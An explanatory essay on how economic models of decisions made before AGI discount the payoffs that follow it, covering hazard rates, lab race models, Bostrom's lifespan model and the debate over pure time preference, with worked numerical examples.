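# Discounting the post-AGI future in models of decisions made before AGI

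## What a discount factor does to a payoff that arrives with AGI

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists use it to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, and a small literature now applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Many of these models treat the arrival of AGI as a single dated event and combine what follows it (profit, wealth, longer lives) into one large value. They then multiply that value by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the later AGI arrives. The discount factor determines how much value a year's delay loses, and so helps determine how long a lab or a government should work on safety before launching AGI.

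Growth economists use such models to weigh faster growth against the chance of extinction, and economists who study competition use them to work out how hard rival labs will race. Philosophers use them to ask when people alive today should want AGI to arrive. Philanthropic planners use the same discount factor when they decide how much to spend on science and on safety.

### The factor and its size

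The weight on a payoff T years away is e^(-rT), where r is the discount rate (written ρ in several papers) and e is about 2.718. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight falls as a payoff moves further into the future. A prize worth 100 on arrival counts today as 100·e^(-rT). The formula follows from the assumption that the weight falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time.

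Models that count in whole years use 1/(1+r)^T instead, and the two forms stay close at ordinary rates. At 3 percent over 30 years, the yearly form gives 0.412 and the continuous form gives 0.407. At 10 percent, they give 0.057 and 0.050.

| Discount rate | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 percent | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 10 percent | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

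Suppose one planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent. They roughly agree on the present value of a payoff that arrives with AGI if AGI is two years away, but their valuations differ by a factor of fifteen if it is thirty years away.

The table gives the weight of the whole prize, which matters when a planner compares the prize with something that falls due now, such as the cost of a research programme. It can mislead a reader about the effect of delay, because one more year of waiting reduces the prize's present value by the same share whatever T is. At a discount rate of 3 percent, moving AGI from year 2 to year 3 reduces that value by about 3 percent, and so does moving it from year 30 to year 31.

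### Why the curve is exponential

Many declining curves would shrink a distant payoff, but the exponential has the advantage that a plan someone makes with it today is still the one they prefer when the date comes.

Suppose a lab can launch in year 10 and collect 100, or keep testing until year 12 and collect 115. At a constant discount rate of 3 percent a year, the two extra years multiply the later payoff by 0.94. That makes it worth 108 in year 10, so the lab plans to wait. When year 10 comes, the lab still waits, because it applies the same 0.94 to the same two-year gap.

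Suppose the lab now discounts the nearest two years at 10 percent a year and everything beyond them at 3 percent. Today, the gap between year 10 and year 12 is discounted at 3 percent a year, so the lab again plans to wait. By year 10, those two years are the nearest ones and are discounted at 10 percent. The later prize is then worth only 94, so the lab launches, even though the technology hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new.

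According to HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of optimal saving, argued in 1928 that a person who discounts future utility (wellbeing, in economists' terms) must discount all of it at one constant rate, or else change the plan when the date draws near. The classic paper on such reversals is Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006) show in Ramsey's growth model that the plan that is best at the start stays best under a constant rate, but the later self rejects it under other rates. This matters for AGI because a lab that promises to pause before deployment makes that plan years ahead and has to keep it when the payoff is close.

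However, consistency doesn't determine which rate a lab should use. A lab with a constant rate of 10 percent would plan to launch in year 10 and then do so, which is just as consistent as the patient lab's decision to wait. Rates can also differ between calendar years without causing reversals. If everyone expects year 15 to be unusually dangerous, a lab can use a higher rate for that year, because the rate will be the same at every earlier date. Reversals occur when the rate for a year depends on how far away that year is at the time of the decision.

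### A chance of losing the prize works like impatience

A payoff can also lose weight because nobody may be there to collect it. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event such as death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives a total from which the probability of the event can be calculated. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competing AI labs, gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard of catastrophe. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(-0.12), or about 11 percent.

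With a constant hazard of h a year, the chance of getting through T years is e^(-hT), which has the same form as the discount factor. The expected weight on the prize is the product of the two:

e^(-hT) × e^(-rT) = e^(-(h+r)T)

The discount rate and the hazard rate therefore add. A person with no impatience who sees a 1 percent yearly hazard of losing the prize ranks arrival dates the same way as a person who is sure of the prize and discounts it at 1 percent a year. Both give a prize thirty years away a weight of 0.74.

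The risks that enter the discount factor depend on who is deciding. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes a constant chance m in each period that an individual dies, a constant chance M that humanity goes extinct, and no other reason to discount. A selfish individual gives the next period a weight of (1−M)(1−m) and doesn't care which of the two events comes first. For a family line in a population of constant size, the weight is 1−M, because births make up for individual deaths. A social planner's weight converges to the same value in the long run. For example, if m is 1 percent a year and M is 0.1 percent, the individual gives a payoff thirty years away a weight of 0.72, while the family line gives it 0.97, even though both hold the same beliefs.

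Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to take extinction seriously raise their estimate of M, become less patient, and so grow less willing to pay for anything with a late return, even prevention. They make an exception for projects that people believe would lower the extinction risk itself. This exception is large for AGI, since much safety work aims to lower that risk.

A hazard is equivalent to a discount rate only if the decision being modelled doesn't affect it. Halving a hazard of 1 percent a year raises the expected total of a steady yearly benefit from about 100 years' worth to about 200. If the 1 percent is already included in a fixed r, the model can't show this increase, and safety work that halved the hazard would appear to gain nothing. Any hazard that the decision can change therefore needs its own term.

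### What one symbol can hide

A published r may stand for several of these things at once. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. According to a footnote in the paper, the discount rate may reflect myopia, bounded rationality, fear of death or extinction, and views about fairness between generations. It helps to split r into three questions because they require different kinds of evidence.

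Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate that gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later, even if it is certain to come. How large it should be is a question of ethics, or of psychology if the modeller wants to describe how people actually choose. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why an advanced civilisation might hibernate for aeons, makes the case for setting it low, on the grounds that discounting the prices of commodities makes economic sense but discounting value itself may make no sense.

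One reason to discount a payoff that arrives with AGI is that we may not reach it. Hazard rates represent this risk, and the evidence for them concerns mortality, war, disease and technology. A closely related reason is ignorance. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a discount rate to represent the limits of what anyone can know about the far future.

An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a dollar that arrives in a richer world should get less weight even if nobody is impatient. In *Why wait?*, a comparison of waiting problems across biology, economics and machine learning, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive the standard formula. The discount rate on consumption equals pure time preference plus η times the growth rate of consumption, where η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.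 With η at 1, the correction is two percentage points if consumption grows 2 percent a year and thirty points if it grows 30 percent. A payoff measured in dollars needs this correction, but one measured in wellbeing already includes it, so a modeller who applies a consumption discount rate to wellbeing makes the same deduction twice.

We can't tell from high market interest rates alone whether people expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, study AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that people who expect either outcome have reason to save less, which pushes real interest rates up. Even the effect of growth is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises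 from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.

The careful approach is to use separate symbols for the chance of dying and pure time preference. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models mortality explicitly and reserves the discount rate for pure time preference, since a rate that also covered mortality would count the same deaths twice. He starts from a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, or a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, and his middle discount rate is 3 percent. Together they make 5.5 percent, which gives reaching AGI in ten years a weight of 0.58. Someone who looked only at the 3 percent would give it a weight of 0.74.

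### What delay buys

If AGI were equally dangerous on every date, and all the value in the model came after it, any positive discount rate would favour launching at once. Delay can be worthwhile in these models because they let the danger fall with time. The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that launching AGI destroys the payoff. Unlike a hazard rate, it applies only once, at launch. A common assumption is that safety work lowers it at a steady yearly rate a, so that p(t) = p0·e^(-at), where p0 is the probability today. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to AGI, assumes a starker starting point, where the chance of a safe AGI is close to zero with no safety research. In that model, the chance rises towards certainty as research continues, with each further stretch of work adding less.

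In the barest version, a prize B at date T is worth today

(1 − p(T)) × e^(-rT) × B

Waiting raises the chance of success and lowers the discount factor. Suppose the catastrophe probability is 20 percent now and safety work lowers it at 10 percent a year. An immediate launch is worth 0.80 of the prize. After two years the risk is down to 16.4 percent, so the chance of success is 83.6 percent. A planner who discounts at 1 percent a year values that later launch at 0.82 of the prize and waits, while one who discounts at 3 percent values it at 0.79 and launches now, even though they agree on every technical fact. The chance of success grows at about 2.2 percent a year over those two years, which is faster than the first planner's discount rate but slower than the second's. This follows the rule Tannira and Bettencourt find across all their fields, which is to wait while the reward grows faster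 than the discount rate.

Some costs of delay do not depend on r. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese points out that other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, continue during a delay, and that a safe superintelligence could reduce most of them. He argues that delay tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others. Development itself can also be dangerous. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an extra month of research makes all later development safer but adds a month of exposure to risk while the lab learns. If the learning stops in his calibrated model, only the exposure remains, and no lab gains by slowing down, whether it is racing or following a common rule.

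The bare formula also leaves out everything people have before AGI, which affects whether discounting favors an earlier or later launch. In Gan's model, a lab's payoff is the chance of survival times e^(-rT) times its commercial stake, so discounting is a reason to reach AGI sooner. In Bostrom's basic model of lifespans, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date later, because people risk their present lives for extra centuries that are mostly far in the future. The effect reverses if life after AGI is sufficiently better than life now.

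## Writing down what is earned before and after AGI

Anyone who writes down a payoff has to choose whether to give value to the years before AGI, for example as years of life or profit, or to treat them only as a delay before the reward from AGI. They also have to decide what counts after AGI arrives and whether discounting continues past that date. Published models follow four main patterns.

| Payoff | What counts before AGI | What counts after AGI | Discounting |
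|---|---|---|---|
| Prize on arrival | Nothing | One lump sum | Stops at arrival |
| Yearly wellbeing | Each year of life | Each year of life, which may be better | Continues |
| Profit until disaster | Profit at every moment | The same stream, with no arrival date | Continues |
| Race without a discount rate | Nothing, or a benefit per round | A prize | None |

### A prize on arrival

The simplest payoff is a lump sum that a lab collects when it reaches AGI. Gan uses one in his model of competing labs, where each lab maximises

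e^(-H) × e^(-rT) × (w × prize + business)

H is the cumulative hazard from all the labs' development, so e^(-H) is the chance that it causes no catastrophe. T is the lab's own arrival date. Every surviving lab owns a business of a fixed value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. This lab's chance of winning the prize is w.

In Gan's calibration there are three labs, and the prize is worth three times the business. If the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its stake is worth twice the business. At full speed the labs reach AGI after 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe before then, and they discount at 0.25 percent a month. The payoff is therefore 0.25 × 0.956 × 2 = 0.48 times the value of the business. The risk of catastrophe removes three quarters of the stake, and discounting removes only about 4 percent of what is left.

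Because the payoff is a product, discounting reduces it by the same percentage for each extra month, however large the stake is. If the prize and the business were both a thousand times more valuable, the best arrival date would be the same. In this kind of model, an enormous prize is therefore not a reason for haste or for caution.

The payoff leaves out everything a lab earns before AGI. Labs at full speed spend 45 percent of their compute on serving customers, but the earnings from this don't add to their payoff. Gan therefore has to fix the share of compute that goes to safety, since a lab that was free to choose would move its customers' compute into safety without lowering its payoff. The payoff also leaves out losses to people outside the labs.

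*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, does count services during the takeoff. In its model, a lab can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff, and the loss from that delay depends on how much finishing the takeoff would improve customer services.

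### Counting the life people already have

Bostrom counts the wellbeing of people alive today in every year, both before and after launch. Let m0 be the yearly hazard of death before AGI and m1 the lower hazard after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Two totals then summarise what is at stake:

L0 = q0/(m0 + r) and L1 = q1/(m1 + r)

L0 is the discounted value of the rest of people's lives if AGI never comes. L1 is the value, at launch, of the life that follows if the launch succeeds. The expected value of launching at time t is

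(1 − e^(-(m0+r)t)) × L0 + e^(-(m0+r)t) × (1 − p(t)) × L1

The first term covers life before the launch, and the second covers life after it. (In Bostrom's own notation, ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate of safety progress.)

He assumes that a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose a year of life is equally good before and after AGI and the discount rate is 3 percent. L0 is then 18.2 discounted years of life and L1 is 32.6. Suppose also that the catastrophe probability is 20 percent today and that safety work lowers it at a rate of 10 percent a year.

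| What the planner counts | Launch now | Launch in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Only life after AGI | 26.05 | 25.24 |
| Life before AGI as well | 26.05 | 26.21 |

A planner who counts only life after AGI will launch now, because a year's delay loses more value than the extra safety adds. A planner with the same beliefs about risk and the same discount rate who also counts life before AGI will wait. Their calculations differ only by 0.97, the discounted value of the year that people live while waiting. An immediate launch puts that year at risk, along with all the other years people already expect to have.

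Launching AGI therefore means giving up the 18.2 years people could expect without it for a chance of 32.6. With these numbers, never launching is better than launching now if the probability of catastrophe is above 44 percent. In a model that counts only a prize when AGI arrives, never launching is worth zero, so launching is better whenever it has any chance of success.

The two payoffs lead to similar launch dates when life after AGI is much better than life now. If a year after AGI were ten times as good as a year before it, waiting one year would lose about 8 discounted years of life and gain only 0.97, so both planners would launch now. A prize on arrival is a reasonable simplification when the prize is very large compared with what people already have.

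Bostrom's payoff covers only people who exist today, so it leaves out the later generations that a catastrophe would prevent. Bostrom also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, but he notes that p can instead stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

### Discounting after arrival

In the wellbeing model, discounting continues through life after AGI. Without discounting, a successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, or 35 times as many. At a 3 percent discount rate, it raises discounted years from 18.2 to 32.6, only 1.8 times as many. Discounting reduces the value of life after a successful launch much more than the value of the life people put at risk, which is why greater impatience can favour a later launch.

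If a model represents the post-AGI future as a lump sum, it discounts only the years before AGI arrives, and a modeller who raises the discount rate r usually leaves the lump sum unchanged. That is inconsistent if the lump sum stands for a stream of benefits, because a higher r also lowers the stream's value on arrival. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and then yields a benefit of 1 every year for ever. The stream is worth 1/r on arrival, so its value today is 90 at a discount rate of 1 percent and 3.7 at 10 percent. If the modeller keeps the lump sum at 100 for both rates, the values are 90 and 37.

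This error doesn't change the best date for collecting the prize, because that date doesn't depend on the prize's size. But the error matters when a planner compares the prize with a cost paid today. The impatient planner with the fixed prize would pay ten times too much for a safety programme.

### Profits that a disaster ends

Firms that already sell AI have something to lose before AGI arrives. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two such firms, which earn profit continuously until a disaster ends it for both. Each firm's payoff is

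∫ e^(-rt − Λ(t)) × e^(αA − βA') dt

where the integral runs from now on without end. Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard up to time t. A is the firm's own capability and A' is its rival's. Profit rises at rate α with the first and falls at rate β with the second.

In this payoff, a firm earns more as its AI becomes more capable, with no arrival date or prize. A firm that takes a risk could lose its current income as well as its future growth. As in Bostrom's model, the time before any breakthrough has value of its own.

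This model also restricts the discount rate r more than the other models do. If both firms develop at full speed, their profits grow at rate α − β, and without a disaster the discounted total would be infinite unless r were higher than that rate. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that r > α − β. If profits can grow at 5 percent a year, for example, this assumption rules out a planner who discounts at 1 percent.

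The value of pausing also depends on the source of the danger. In this model, the danger comes from having AI that is ahead of safety, so a firm that pauses is still exposed until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that the danger comes from developing the technology. Once both firms stop developing it, the hazard is zero and each keeps earning its current profit forever, a stream worth that profit divided by r.

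The discount rate then does not affect whether a firm should keep developing after its rival has stopped. Suppose further development would raise the firm's profit at 3 percent a year and carry a disaster hazard of 2 percent a year. The firm should continue however patient it is, because the gain and the risk both apply to all its later profit. If the firm instead earned a prize when AGI arrived, it would have to wait for its gain, and its patience would matter.

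Neither model can represent a sudden jump in value when AGI arrives. Both also leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took social losses into account.

### Races without a discount rate

Some models of competition have no discount rate. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that happens in a single step. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

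In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a winner with safety level s has an expected payoff of s, and each loser has an expected payoff of (1 − k)s. Everyone gets zero if there is a disaster. The number k measures enmity between the teams. When k is 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, and when k is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

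Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's level, s. Winning is then worth at most s − 0.2 to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − k)s. If k is 1, the runner-up will overtake whenever s is above 0.2, so the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If k is 0.4, the leader can raise s to 0.5 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

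More teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and k is 1, Bova and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. Lowering k to 0.5 reduces the two-team risk to 67 percent.

The race could take two years or thirty without changing any of these results, because a common discount factor would reduce every payoff in the same proportion. The model explains why teams cut safety, but it doesn't show how long a delay is worth accepting, because in the model nobody would lose anything by getting AGI later if all the teams chose full safety.

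*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an evolutionary race between two labs for a prize B, which takes W rounds to win at a safe lab's speed. The labs share a market benefit b in each round. A safe lab bears a cost c per round. An unsafe lab avoids this cost and works v times as fast, so it finishes in W/v rounds, but with probability p_r it suffers a disaster and loses everything. If others discover its unsafe work in any round, it earns no market benefit for that round.

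Han and colleagues divide each lab's payoff by the number of rounds. The table uses their formulas with B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5, p_r = 0.6 and a 50 percent chance of discovery. Here u is the unsafe lab's average market benefit per round, which depends on its rival.

| Lab | Rival | Payoff per round | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51.0 | 1.0 |
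| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_r)(vB/W + u) | 60.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_r)(vB/(2W) + u) | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Market benefit − c | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the short race, a lab earns more by abandoning safety, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe labs earn much less than two safe ones. In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and safety is the better choice whether its rival is safe or unsafe.

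Dividing by the number of rounds has the same effect as impatience. If labs compared totals instead, two unsafe labs would share the same prize B as two safe ones, however early they finished. Averaging makes B count for v = 1.5 times as much for the unsafe labs, so when the prize dominates, they do better than two safe labs if p_r is below 1 − 1/v, or 33 percent here.

In a race of 100 rounds, where the unsafe labs save 33 rounds, an exponential discount rate of about 1.2 percent a round would give the same advantage. In a race of 10,000 rounds, the equivalent rate would be only 0.012 percent. Doubling the length of a race halves the prize per round, however long the race was to begin with. But at an exponential discount rate of 3 percent a round, going from 10 rounds to 20 would leave 74 percent of the prize's value, while going from 100 to 200 would leave only 5 percent.

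Labs in this model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the prize dominates, safety has the advantage only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent here. If p_r is between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe labs take over even though all labs would earn more if they were all safe. In long races, safe labs may instead take over even when all labs would earn more by taking risks.

"Everyone" means only the labs, and in the main version a disaster harms only the lab that caused it. Another gap in the payoff table is that a safe lab doesn't get the prize if an unsafe lab beats it and then suffers a disaster.

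### When the arrival date is uncertain

Planners rarely know the time T until AGI arrives, so they need the expected value of the discount factor e^(-rT), which is higher than the factor at the average date. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or 18 years, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The discount factor is 0.905 for the early date and 0.407 for the late one, so the expected factor is 0.656. The factor at the average date of 10 years is 0.607, so using that date undervalues what is earned after AGI by about 7 percent.

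This is because the discount curve flattens over time. Moving arrival from year 10 to year 2 raises the discount factor by 0.298, while moving it from year 10 to year 18 lowers it by only 0.200. At this discount rate, the gamble is worth as much as certain arrival in 8.4 years.

A common way to model uncertainty is to give AGI a constant chance λ of arriving per unit of time, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The average wait is then 1/λ. Weighting the discount factor for each date by the probability of that date gives

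∫ λe^(-λT) × e^(-rT) dT = λ/(λ + r)

With λ at 10 percent a year, the average wait is 10 years, and the expected discount factor, λ/(λ + r), is 0.667 at a discount rate r of 5 percent. Discounting from the average arrival date gives a lower factor, and the gap grows with the discount rate. At 1 percent, the two methods give 0.909 and 0.905, and at 10 percent they give 0.500 and 0.368. If the planner also faces a constant hazard h of losing the prize before AGI arrives, the expected factor becomes λ/(λ + r + h).

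These calculations imply that a planner should prefer an uncertain date to a certain one with the same average. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) shows that the standard theory requires people to like risk about when a fixed payment arrives. But in an experiment with real incentives, almost all subjects violated this requirement. A modeller who wants to predict how investors or voters will react to uncertain AGI dates therefore can't rely on the expected discount factor alone.

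Uncertainty about the arrival date can also lower the value of the prize if an early arrival is more dangerous. Suppose the catastrophe probability is 50 percent today and falls at 10 percent a year, and AGI goes into use as soon as it arrives. With a discount rate of 5 percent, arrival in year 2 is worth 0.534 of the prize and arrival in year 18 is worth 0.373, an average of 0.454. Certain arrival in year 10 would be worth 0.495, so using the average date now overvalues the prize. The extra danger of an early launch cancels most of the gain from lighter discounting, so arrival in year 2 is worth only 0.039 more than arrival in year 10, while arrival in year 18 is worth 0.122 less. A modeller should therefore calculate the payoff for each possible date, including the risk, before taking the average.

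## Choosing the discount rate

Each of these payoffs needs a value for r, and published values range from near zero to more than 10 percent a year. Much of this spread exists because the rates are meant for different decision-makers or apply to different things. A rate that suits a company deciding whether to build a factory can be badly wrong for a planner who measures benefits in years of life.

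### Whose decision it is

A company's discount rate is the return it requires before it will invest. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief executives of large American companies and reported in 1995 that the average required return was 12.2 percent a year after inflation. The labs in Gan's model use a rate of about 3 percent. At 12.2 percent, the 18 months they need to reach AGI would reduce the prize's present value by 17 percent rather than 4 percent. But companies require high returns partly because projects can fail, so a model that already includes a chance of catastrophe or of losing the race should use a lower rate than companies do.

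Governments publish rates for judging public projects. The UK Treasury has used 3.5 percent after inflation since the 2003 edition of its Green Book. In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in 2003 to use both 3 percent, roughly what savers earn on safe assets, and 7 percent, roughly what private capital earns before tax. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance in 2025.

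A person who hopes to live to see AGI has to discount it for the chance of dying first. With 40 years of life expectancy and a constant hazard, the chance of death is 2.5 percent a year, which gives AGI in ten years a weight of 0.78. With ten years of life expectancy, the hazard is 10 percent and the weight is 0.37. People actually discount the future much more steeply. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average rate was about 33 percent a year, although economists usually use about 5 percent in models of the whole economy. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals. A modeller needs the observed rates to predict what people will do, but can start from mortality tables to advise them.

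For an impartial planner, the best evidence of expert opinion is a survey by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018). *Discounting Disentangled* reports figures from 185 of the 627 economists they contacted, all of whom had published on discounting. The question concerned a global public project with effects over more than a hundred years, whose benefits the economists were to treat as certain. The median answer was 2 percent, answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent, and 92 percent of respondents could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Respondents who relied only on forecasts of financial returns tended to recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied only on ethics.

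The same division lay behind a well-known dispute over climate policy. The Stern Review, which Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government, used a central rate of 1.4 percent on ethical grounds. William Nordhaus used 4.5 percent, based on observed returns. Stern's rate gives a benefit a century away 22 times as much weight as Nordhaus's does.

| Decision-maker | Yearly rate | Weight on a payoff in 10 years |
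|---|---|---|
| Large US companies, 1995 | 12.2 percent | 0.30 |
| US government | 3 and 7 percent | 0.74 and 0.50 |
| UK government | 3.5 percent | 0.70 |
| Median expert in the survey | 2 percent | 0.82 |
| Stern Review | 1.4 percent | 0.87 |

The Stern Review's discount rate was 1.4 percent a year. Pure time preference accounted for 0.1 points of that, and Stern added the other 1.3 because he expected later generations to be richer. People often describe the whole rate as close to zero, but only the pure time preference was.

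### Wellbeing or consumption

The rates in the table apply to money or consumption, but many models of AGI measure outcomes in wellbeing. The Ramsey rule, the standard formula for the discount rate on consumption, relates that rate to the discount rate on wellbeing.

Suppose a planner compares one small unit of consumption today with one in year t. Today's unit adds u'(c0) to wellbeing, where u'(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit when people already consume c. The later unit adds u'(ct), which the planner multiplies by e^(-δt), where δ is pure time preference. In terms of today's consumption, the later unit is therefore worth

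e^(-δt) × u'(ct)/u'(c0)

Economists usually assume that u'(c) = c^(-η). If η is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. When consumption grows at rate g, ct is e^(gt) times c0, so the ratio u'(ct)/u'(c0) is e^(-ηgt). The weight becomes

e^(-δt) × e^(-ηgt) = e^(-(δ + ηg)t)

and the discount rate on consumption is

r = δ + ηg

Tannira and Bettencourt reach the same condition by considering a saver who gives up one unit of consumption today, invests it and consumes the proceeds later. If the saver has already chosen the best plan, this change can't raise total wellbeing, so the return on the investment must equal δ + ηg.

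If AGI raised growth from 2 percent to 30 percent, a planner with δ at 1 percent would need a much higher discount rate, and a higher η would make the increase larger.

| η | Rate at 2 percent growth | Rate at 30 percent growth | Weight after 10 years at 2 percent growth | Weight after 10 years at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | 31 percent | 0.74 | 0.045 |
| 1.5 | 4 percent | 46 percent | 0.67 | 0.010 |
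| 2 | 5 percent | 61 percent | 0.61 | 0.002 |

Suppose AGI arrives in ten years, and a modeller wants to value a small amount of extra consumption ten years after that. With η at 1, the discount rate is 3 percent in the first decade and 31 percent in the second, so the extra consumption gets a weight of 0.033. Using 3 percent throughout gives 0.55, which is 16 times too high, because it omits the growth that would make people 20 times richer by the later date than when AGI arrived. The surveyed rates also omit growth this fast, since the highest long-run growth forecast from any of Drupp and colleagues' respondents was 5 percent.

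The value of η is hard to settle because the same number measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike being richer at one date than at another. The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* can't separate the two, and Growiec and Prettner found its results extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Respondents to Drupp and colleagues' survey gave values for η from 0 to 5, with a median of 1.

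To value AGI itself, the modeller should work out wellbeing with and without AGI and discount the difference at δ alone. Even the correct Ramsey rate is unsuitable here, because it applies to one more unit of consumption in a world whose growth is already settled, and AGI would change that growth. With η at 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a twentyfold increase is worth only about 4.3 times as much as a doubling. A modeller who enters the twentyfold increase as a sum of money treats the last dollar as worth as much as the first.

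### The dispute over pure time preference

The Ramsey rule does not specify the value of δ. Ramsey thought δ should be zero, and in 1928 he called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. As Drupp and colleagues recount, the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod took the same view, which follows from a utilitarian ethics that gives every generation's wellbeing equal weight.

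In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against discounting for time alone by comparing distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and Parfit saw no better reason to discount by the year. He accepted that a later benefit may deserve less weight because it is less certain or because it goes to richer people. But he thought planners should state those reasons separately, since they don't grow stronger at a fixed percentage every year. Even a rate of 1 percent makes one death today count for as much as 148 deaths 500 years from now.

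On the other side, Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate partly because he thought morality allows us to favour ourselves and our own generation to some extent. Parfit had earlier argued that such favouritism might justify giving our children more weight than our great-grandchildren, but that the weight should level off rather than keep falling towards zero. He also thought it did not excuse inflicting serious harm. This second point is the stronger one for AGI, because a dangerous launch would put later generations at risk as well as affect how much we leave them.

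Arrow also argued that a zero rate demands too much of people alive today. Suppose investment earns a return R and all growth comes from saving, so that saving a share s of income makes consumption grow at sR. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

s = (R − δ)/(ηR)

With R at 5 percent, η at 1.5 and δ at zero, people should save 67 percent of their income. Raising δ to 2 percent lowers this to 40 percent. If η is 1 and δ is zero, they should save everything, so consumption is always put off and the problem has no sensible solution. One response is to choose a higher η, which gives more weight to the fact that today's savers are poorer than the people they save for. With η at 3, the share falls to 33 percent even if δ is zero. Parfit preferred a direct limit on the sacrifice any generation owes, which makes the burden bearable without treating later wellbeing as less important.

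Economists such as Nordhaus instead base the discount rate on people's observed choices. If people demand a return of 4 or 5 percent before they will save, a government that invests their money at 1 percent seems to override their preferences. But preferring a holiday this year to one next year does not show how much weight a stranger's life in the next century should get. Measured patience also varies with context. In the studies that Growiec and Prettner review, people were less patient about health than about money, and more patient in natural surroundings than in cities.

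Experts still disagree about δ. In Drupp and colleagues' survey, the most common answer was zero, and 38 percent of respondents chose 0.1 percent or less. But the median was 0.5 percent, the mean was 1.1 percent, and one respondent chose 8 percent.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) shows how much depends on δ. It examines whether faster science is worth having if it also brings forward the ability to engineer deadly viruses, using forecasts from experts in the relevant fields and from superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions. With the experts' estimates of extinction risk, one version of the model counts faster science as harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. A steady stream of current welfare is worth exactly 100 years at a discount rate of 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, Stern's pure time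 preference, it is worth 1,000 years, which would put the future well past the threshold. But the superforecasters' estimates were 140 times lower, and with those, faster science would be harmful only if the future had an extremely high value.

### What the rate already contains

A published rate often includes risks that a model of AGI represents elsewhere. The UK's 3.5 percent rate consists of 0.5 points for pure time preference, 1 point for catastrophes that would wipe out a project's benefits, and 2 points for growth. Stern's 0.1 percent is entirely an allowance for the risk of extinction.

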